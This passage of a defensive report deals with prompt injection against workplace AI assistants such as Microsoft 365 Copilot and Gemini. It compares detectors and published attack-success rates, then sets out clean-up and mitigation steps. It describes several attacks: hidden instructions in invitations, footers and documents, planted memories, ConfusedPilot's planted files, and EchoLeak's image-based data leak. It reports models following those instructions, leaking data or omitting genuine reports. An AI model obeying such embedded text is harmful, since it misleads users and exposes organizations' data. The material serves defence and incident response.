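Abdelnabi and colleagues think text classifiers did badly because legitimate emails are full of instructions. They suggest that future detectors check whom an instruction addresses, whether the action fits the current task and whether the user asked for it. Such a detector might have caught Miggo's calendar invitation, whose instruction looked like a reasonable request.

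### Whether a detector can judge text that attacks it

iTnews reports that Håkon Måløy objects to detectors because they have to read the same hostile text as the model they protect, which exposes them to the same influence.

The contest supports part of this argument. Each defence failed against some teams, and one team in six beat all of them together on the leak level. But the judge, which also read every hostile email, still caught at least 96% of the attacks in both phases, so a detector can be useful even if hostile text sometimes fools it.

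Some detectors are less exposed to hidden instructions than others. OCR can misread a letter, but an instruction addressed to an AI model won't make OCR ignore a paragraph. TaskTracker uses the influence that worries Måløy. If hostile text changes a model's internal state, that change is evidence of an attack.

Several imperfect checks can do much better than one if they fail on different attacks. If two detectors miss fractions *m*₁ and *m*₂ of attacks, and their failures are independent, an attack gets past both with probability

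*m*₁ × *m*₂.

In the first phase, the text classifier missed 39.6% of attacks and the earliest version of TaskTracker missed 23.9%. If their failures were independent, 9.5% of attacks would get past both. The measured figure was 11.0%, so the two detectors mostly failed on different emails.

Combining similar detectors helps less. A newer version of TaskTracker missed 11.9% of attacks. If its misses had been independent of the earliest version's, the two together would have missed only 2.8%. They missed 7.3%, probably because they shared some weaknesses. An organization that buys three classifiers trained on similar examples may therefore get much less protection than their separate scores suggest.

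Microsoft (2025) describes combining methods that usually work, such as classifiers, with fixed rules that block known ways of sending data out. For Copilot's memory, Microsoft runs classifiers that remove malicious text before anything is saved, and separately checks whether each explicit request to save a memory fits the user's task. The second check can stop an unwanted memory even if the classifiers don't recognize the instruction behind it.

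Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), a notice to administrators, describes another layer in Defender for Office 365, Microsoft's email security service. Since early July, Defender has scanned email for prompt injection and automatically quarantined messages when it detects an attack with high confidence. The feature is on by default for customers with Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5 licences. Collab365's *Defender blocks hostile email prompts before Copilot sees them* points out that the feature checks incoming email, not every file, Teams message or web page. It would miss a malicious market analysis that an employee downloaded from a website, as in Måløy's example.

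Måløy is right that an attacker can look for text that passes every check, and the contest shows that some people succeed. Separate checks still make that search longer and stop more careless or copied attacks.

### How often models obey

An instruction that escapes detection does harm only if the model follows it. The published rates at which recent models follow such instructions vary widely, largely because the tests differ.

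| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, reported by The Decoder | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, reported by The Decoder | 15 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 500 new attack emails, Abdelnabi and colleagues | One per email | 2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 new attack emails, Abdelnabi and colleagues | One per email | 18% |
| GPT-5, with high reasoning effort | Emails from the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues | No rewriting for this model | 23% |
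| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Short passages, Geng and colleagues | One per passage | 31% |
| GPT-5 | Short passages, Geng and colleagues | One per passage | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Short passages, Geng and colleagues | One per passage | 83% |

None of these figures covers the models that the leading companies released in autumn 2026. The Gray Swan results for Opus 5 are the closest guide to those models, but they apply to only one company's model.

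The measured success rate of attacks on GPT-5 varies widely with the test used. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite earlier results in which at most 0.2% of attacks succeeded in standard tests of AI agents. In their own test, the rate was more than 100 times as high, and in Geng and colleagues' test it was about three times higher than that.

Part of the difference comes from what each test counted as a successful attack. In Geng's test, the model only had to include something like an advertisement, a phishing link or a false error message in its answer, and GPT-5 often did this while also answering the user's question correctly. In the email test, the model had to send a message that nobody had requested, which is a much more obvious departure from its task.

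Attack success rates also depend on the number of attempts allowed. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 both have a rate of about 2%, but GPT-5.2's is for single attempts and Opus 5's is for up to 15. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 26% of the time. A 2% success rate over 15 independent attempts implies a rate of about 0.13% per attempt.

These conversions are rough, because the tests used different attacks and a skilled attacker learns from each failure. Still, even at 0.13% per attempt, an attacker who got one malicious email into the model's input for each of 1,000 employees could expect about one success.

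## Removing instructions and limiting the harm

A clean-up usually starts when somebody notices a wrong figure or a strange recommendation in an assistant's answer. Deleting the message or file responsible may leave copies in replies, new documents and the assistant's memory, and it doesn't correct decisions based on the answer. None of the sources cited here describes a real organization doing such a clean-up, so the steps below are based on vendors' documentation, experiments, and Smith's advice for people who have already used a suspicious file with Copilot for Word.

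Smith recommends that people stop sharing the file and everything Copilot made from it, then save the versions with a record of the prompt, sources, user and time. The later searches depend on this record. Investigators should keep the saved material where the assistant can't retrieve it, because the assistant could follow an embedded instruction in a saved copy. An email that quotes the instruction to warn staff creates the same risk.

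### Finding what the assistant read

According to Microsoft's audit documentation, an organization with auditing switched on automatically gets a record of each Copilot interaction. The record includes the user, the time, the application, the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed, and whether it read, created or changed them. A field for each item shows whether Microsoft detected an XPIA in it. A negative value doesn't prove the item is safe, because an undetected attack would leave the same entry as a harmless file.

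The record identifies the prompt and the reply by number but doesn't include their text. An investigator can read the conversation in eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for finding content in legal cases and internal investigations. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says only that another tool "attempts to retrieve" the chat text.

Google Workspace spreads the same information across several places. Google (2024) added an event to the Drive log for each file that Gemini reads to answer a request, and Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) announced a similar event for Gmail messages. Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* describes a separate log of what people did with Gemini, such as summarizing a thread. According to Suitebriar's *Google Vault now supports the Gemini app*, administrators can search and export the Gemini app's prompts and replies in Vault, Google's archiving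 tool. An investigator may have to match these records by user and time.

Google (2026) has since extended logging to Gemini Notebook. The Drive and Gmail announcements don't mention Calendar, although most of the published attacks on Gemini hid the instructions in an invitation. An organization can create a harmless test event, ask Gemini about it, and check whether any log records that Gemini read it.

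When an answer looks suspicious, someone has to read the extracted text of every item the log lists behind it, because the instruction may not be visible on the page. Smith points out that Word's Document Inspector finds text formatted as hidden but misses white text on a white background, so exporting a copy to plain text is safer. Some characters don't display even in plain text, and finding them takes software that lists every character.

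### Correcting the source

The item that misled the assistant may be a copy. Searching for the hidden instruction's wording and sorting the results by date can help investigators find the original source, such as a supplier's first email or an edited company template. A template's version history may show who changed it and when, and investigators can use that date to decide how far back to look for affected documents.

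If a template or signature keeps inserting the instruction, the organization should correct that template or signature before deleting copies of the instruction, or new ones will appear during the clean-up. Correcting a template does not change documents that people have already made from it or copies of it they have saved elsewhere. An employee who set up the same signature on a phone and a computer may have to change it on both. The Microsoft and Google documents cited here give no procedure for this step.

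Only the supplier can correct a supplier's footer. Until it does, the organization can quarantine the supplier's mail or keep it out of the assistant's searches. Both options are awkward if the supplier is important.

### Finding copies

Copies made by ordinary software, such as quoted replies and new files from a template, usually keep the original wording, so a phrase search can find many of them. Microsoft's instructions for finding and deleting email describe searches by sender, date, subject and exact phrase. Microsoft also published ready-made searches for the promotional links designed to plant memories. These searches check email and Teams messages, but cover at most the last 30 days.

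An AI model may reword the instructions when it copies them, as happened in the agent worm experiments. An exact search misses reworded copies, but the audit log can help find them because it records which files each session read and wrote. The investigator lists every session that read the carrier, checks each file those sessions created or changed, and repeats the process for any file that contains a copy. If 12 sessions read a market analysis carrying the instructions and three of them produced affected reports, which eight later sessions read, the investigator has 20 sessions to review instead of a whole archive.

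Each search finds much of what the other misses. Quoting an email or opening a template preserves the wording but leaves no entry in the Copilot log, because Copilot isn't involved. If Copilot rewrites the text, the wording changes but the log has an entry. Neither search catches a reworded passage that an employee pasted by hand from a chat window into a document, which is an ordinary thing to do.

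### Removing copies

Microsoft designed its eDiscovery purge for incidents such as a confidential message accidentally sent to a large group, so it is poorly suited to removing a footer that appears in years of correspondence.

| Situation | What the purge does |
|---|---|
| Many copies in one mailbox | Deletes up to 10 per run through PowerShell, or 100 through Microsoft Graph with premium features |
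| Search covers more than 50,000 mailboxes | Fails, so the administrator has to divide the search |
| Files in SharePoint or OneDrive | Can't delete them |
| Items that Microsoft's search could not index | Leaves them in place |
| Mailbox under a litigation hold | Hides 10 items from the user, but can't permanently delete them or move on to others |

A mailbox with 340 affected messages would need 34 purges at a limit of ten messages each, or four at a limit of a hundred. Microsoft strongly advises against repeating the purge to get round the limits and recommends the clean-up tools in Defender for Office 365 for larger jobs. It warns that searching by message ID without the premium features can cause "unexpected data loss", so an administrator can't safely search by the audit log's message IDs in the basic version. Microsoft's *Graph API for purge enhancements to include Exchange items*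 (2024) says the Graph version also covers calendar invitations.

Google's investigation tool can delete or quarantine messages, but only in certain editions, mainly the more expensive business and education ones. It can't search data in messages that someone has deleted from Trash.

Both companies' tools work on whole messages. Deleting a colleague's reply to remove the supplier's footer quoted in it would also delete what the colleague wrote, which may be the only record of an agreement. Hiding the thread from the assistant is often better.

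An organization cannot delete messages it has already sent to other organizations. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* warns that documents carrying a copied instruction could spread to partners through ordinary sharing. The sender can only tell recipients which files to remove, preferably without quoting the instruction.

A backup may contain the last clean copy of a template, but restoring the wrong version brings the instruction back. Investigators should keep a list of what they removed and search again after any restoration.

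### Retention rules and legal holds

Many organizations have to keep certain records for a fixed period, and a legal hold forbids them to destroy material that may matter in a lawsuit. Microsoft explains that a message purged from a mailbox on hold moves to a folder the user can't open and stays there until the hold expires or, if it has no end date, until someone removes it. Microsoft recommends its Priority Cleanup feature for deleting items on hold. Whether the organization may use it is a question for its lawyers, particularly if the message is evidence of the attack.

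A hidden instruction can't do harm if the assistant can't read the record that contains it. Copilot uses only content its user has permission to open, so it shouldn't be able to read a message in that folder, although Microsoft doesn't state this in its instructions. The basic purge option, soft deletion, is less safe because the user can recover the message.

An administrator can hide the files in a whole SharePoint site by taking the site out of search, which also removes it from the shared semantic index. A related control, Restricted Content Discovery, now hides even files that a user opened recently, following a change that Microsoft scheduled for late July 2026. The files stay where they are, so the organization can meet its duty to keep them. However, employees can no longer find them through Copilot or Microsoft 365 search, and the site loses its Copilot buttons and menus.

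### How long deleted content remains searchable

An assistant that searches a stored index can still use a file after someone has deleted it. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) measured how long this lasts in Microsoft 365 Copilot. They put documents in SharePoint, removed either a whole document or just the relevant text, and repeated the same question until Copilot's answer changed.

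| What the researchers removed | Copilot still used it in answers for | Copilot still used it in new documents for |
|---|---|---|
| False text, keeping the file | 74 seconds | 39 seconds |
| A whole file of false information | 42 seconds | Not observed |
| Genuine text, keeping the file | 183 seconds | 143 seconds |
| A whole genuine file | 164 seconds | Not observed |

During this window, Copilot's citation could lead to a page that no longer existed. An attacker inside the company could plant a false sales report, wait for Copilot to repeat it, and delete the report before anyone traced it. The audit record includes the name and ID of each file Copilot reads, which should make such an attack harder to hide today.

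These measurements are out of date because Microsoft has changed Copilot repeatedly since 2024. Microsoft's current documentation on the semantic index gives update times for new and edited files but not for deleted ones, and it describes no way to refresh the index on demand.

The delay can be much longer for outside systems that an organization has connected to Copilot. Microsoft warns that it may not detect deletions in those systems immediately, and encourages administrators to schedule checks less than 14 days apart. A deleted item could therefore stay in the index for nearly two weeks even if the organization follows this advice.

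An organization can measure how long the assistant in either company's product keeps reporting information from a deleted file. It creates a file about an invented project with an invented budget, confirms that the assistant can report the budget, deletes the file, and asks for the budget in new chats until the assistant can no longer report it. It should test every connected system separately.

### Inspecting memory and old conversations

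Users can delete Copilot's saved memories by hand, but an organization may have thousands of users. Microsoft says administrators can search, export and delete memories with eDiscovery and Microsoft Graph Explorer. Copilot stores memories in a separate mailbox folder, but they have the same item type as the user's contacts, so an administrator who deleted everything of that type would also delete the address book.

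Retention rules for chats don't apply to memories. If an organization deletes Copilot chats after three months, a malicious memory can outlast the conversation that explains it. Microsoft's *Retention for Copilot Memory* (August 2026) describes a feature, then still in development, that would preserve earlier versions of memories for investigators.

Copilot also has "communication memory", which it derives from a user's messages. According to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot*, a user can remove such a memory only by deleting the message or email it came from. This could conflict with a legal hold, so an organization with held mail should check whether hiding the source from the user is enough to remove the memory. Administrators can also switch off the personalization setting, but that disables all of Copilot's memory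 features.

An agent can extract a deleted memory again from old conversations, so those need to be cleared too. Microsoft's *Investigate and delete Copilot activity with eDiscovery* gives a limit of ten items per mailbox for each deletion, so clearing a long history is slow.

### Work that stays wrong

Removing an instruction doesn't undo what it has already done. If the instruction made Copilot report a company's revenue as $4 million instead of $8 million, a manager who budgets 10% of revenue for marketing would set aside $400,000 instead of $800,000. The budget contains no hidden text, so neither a phrase search nor an injection classifier would flag it. If the manager typed the figure in by hand, the budget wouldn't be in Copilot's log. Somebody has to ask the people who received the report what they used it for.

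Smith recommends checking figures, names, decisions and deadlines against trusted records, then restoring a known-good version of the document instead of deleting only the suspicious line. This works if Copilot edited a report that was once correct, although it also discards any corrections made since that version. A report that Copilot wrote from scratch may have been wrong from the start, so the author has to rebuild it from the accounts.

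Missing information is harder to spot than a wrong number. RoyChowdhury and colleagues showed that a planted document could make Copilot ignore a genuine report on the same subject, and that another could make it omit its citations. A reader who checked every statement in the answer would not learn that the genuine report existed. For important decisions, asking the original question again after the clean-up may reveal what was missing.

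The period to check runs from the arrival of the item carrying the hidden instructions until the assistant can no longer retrieve any copy of it. Payments, messages to customers and official filings are the hardest to reverse, so it makes sense to check them first.

### Stripping content that people don't see

A search can miss a copy of the instructions and a hold can preserve one, so an organization also needs ways to reduce the harm from instructions that remain. One way is to remove hidden text, comments, file properties and invisible characters from a file before the assistant reads it.

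In Li's experiment with the false security certificate, the models never made the false claim when they received text from a clean version of the file. This suggests the possible benefit of stripping in the best case, when it removes everything hidden. Stripping would do nothing against an instruction in a visible footer or an event title.

Much of what such a filter removes is useful. Blind readers need alt text, and an assistant often needs the speaker notes to summarize a presentation well. Removing the invisible text from a scanned PDF makes it unsearchable, and removing a hidden sheet can break the formulas in a spreadsheet. Changing a digitally signed contract invalidates the signature.

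A better arrangement is to leave the original alone and give the assistant a stripped copy. This protects people who read the file themselves, but a blind employee who asks the assistant to describe a slide would still lose the alt text. The organization also has to store two versions and make sure the assistant never reads the original.

### Keeping outside email away from the assistant

Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) describes a control that stops Copilot from citing, summarizing or otherwise using mail from outside the organization. It is part of data loss prevention (DLP), a set of rules on how people and software may use company data. It goes further than the external sender setting for CVE-2026-55145, which isolates outside content before Copilot receives it. The control is off by default and has been in preview since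 June. In November Microsoft postponed its general release from early 2027 to June 2027.

The control does not change the messages. Employees can still read them, and retention and eDiscovery work as before, so it also suits mail that the organization must keep. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a test in which a message from Google stayed in the inbox but Copilot could no longer find it. The control applies to old mail as well as new, so it is useful in a clean-up. Microsoft says changes to a DLP policy for Copilot can take up to four hours to take effect.

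The main drawback, as the supplier example shows, is that an employee who asks for a summary of the week's mail would get one that leaves out mail from customers and suppliers. Office 365 for IT Pros adds that if a company has several Microsoft 365 tenants (separate installations), Copilot treats mail between them as external, even if the company has formally linked them.

The website suggests using an administrative unit, which is a defined group of accounts, to limit the rule to likely targets such as executives. Microsoft's general page on DLP for Copilot says that such policies don't support administrative units, but it doesn't cover the new control. Asböck says in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* that an administrator can choose which users to include, so there is some way to limit the rule.

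Asböck also explains that the rule checks only the sender's domain. A supplier's footer quoted in a colleague's reply should therefore still reach Copilot, as should a supplier's file that an employee has saved to OneDrive. No published test measures how many attacks the rule prevents, but it should stop those that depend on Copilot reading an outsider's email directly, as EchoLeak did.

### Labelling where text came from

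Origin labels let the assistant use outside material while giving that material less authority. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in a three-layer system. The system screens the user's request, uses the origin of retrieved text to rank it below the operator's rules, and checks the reply before the user sees it.

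Across 5,080 harmless and malicious samples, the system cut the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%. The best single-layer defence left it at 38.6%. The system's median delay was 61 milliseconds, too short for most people to notice. But it also wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless samples. In a company whose staff ask 10,000 questions a day, that rate would mean 480 unnecessary interruptions a day.

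The result doesn't show how much the origin labels contributed, because it covers all three layers together and includes attacks typed directly by the user. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, which are old and probably easier to attack than current ones. Even with the protection, about one attack in nine succeeded.

A label is also useful only while it stays attached. When Copilot copies text from a downloaded analysis into a colleague's report, the report looks internal. To prevent this, software would have to label every document the assistant writes after reading outside material. In a company that works closely with customers, most documents might eventually carry the label, and people would stop paying attention to it.

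### Narrowing what the assistant can reach

An organization can also limit what an attacker could steal or change if a hidden instruction works. A good way to decide which permissions to remove first is to consider what an attacker could do with the assistant's tools, which is David C's test for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Office 365 for IT Pros notes that Copilot can open whatever its user can, so an attack on an executive could be especially serious.

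Microsoft lets administrators keep Copilot from using the contents of files and emails with chosen confidentiality labels. The rule doesn't cover calendar invitations, emails sent before 2025 or the contents of files that a user uploads with a prompt. It also depends on employees or software applying the right labels. Copilot's features in Word stop working when someone opens a protected file, so people who handle the most sensitive documents get less help from it than others do.

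The rule can also fail. Willing (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* that a bug detected on 21 January let Copilot summarize confidential messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite DLP policies. Removing a user's access to files they no longer need is more reliable, since Copilot can't use files that the user can't open. This takes administrative work, and employees have to ask for access when their duties change.

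RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested the effect of access limits in a small experiment. When the attacker could open only half of 500 genuine documents on a subject, a planted document took 587 seconds to affect Copilot's answers, compared with 336 seconds when the attacker could open all of them. The limit delayed the attack by about four minutes but did not stop it. The researchers restricted only the attacker's access, so they did not measure how much less data an assistant would leak if its user had fewer permissions.

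### Approval before data leaves

Confirmation prompts, like those Google shows for certain risky actions, let a person stop a leak. They work only if the person sees the recipient and the full content, including any text that would be hidden in the finished message. They also work only for actions that the software recognizes as sending data. In EchoLeak, the data left when the browser loaded an image, which software wouldn't normally ask a person to approve, so filters on links and images are still necessary.

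Frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people click "yes" without reading. Suppose an assistant prepares 40 outside messages a day for one employee, and one of the 10,000 it prepares over 250 working days would leak data. To stop the leak, the employee would have to spot that message among 9,999 harmless ones. Few people would still be reading carefully when it appeared. The documents cited here contain no figures on how many attacks such approvals stop.

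Employees can more easily take each request seriously when the assistant asks less often. If it asked only about recipients the employee had never written to, and these were 5% of the total, the employee would see 500 requests a year, or two a day. This narrower rule would not catch data sent to a regular supplier whose account an attacker had taken over. An organization could add a request whenever a message to a known recipient contains material from a confidential file, but this would mean more interruptions for staff who handle such files every day.
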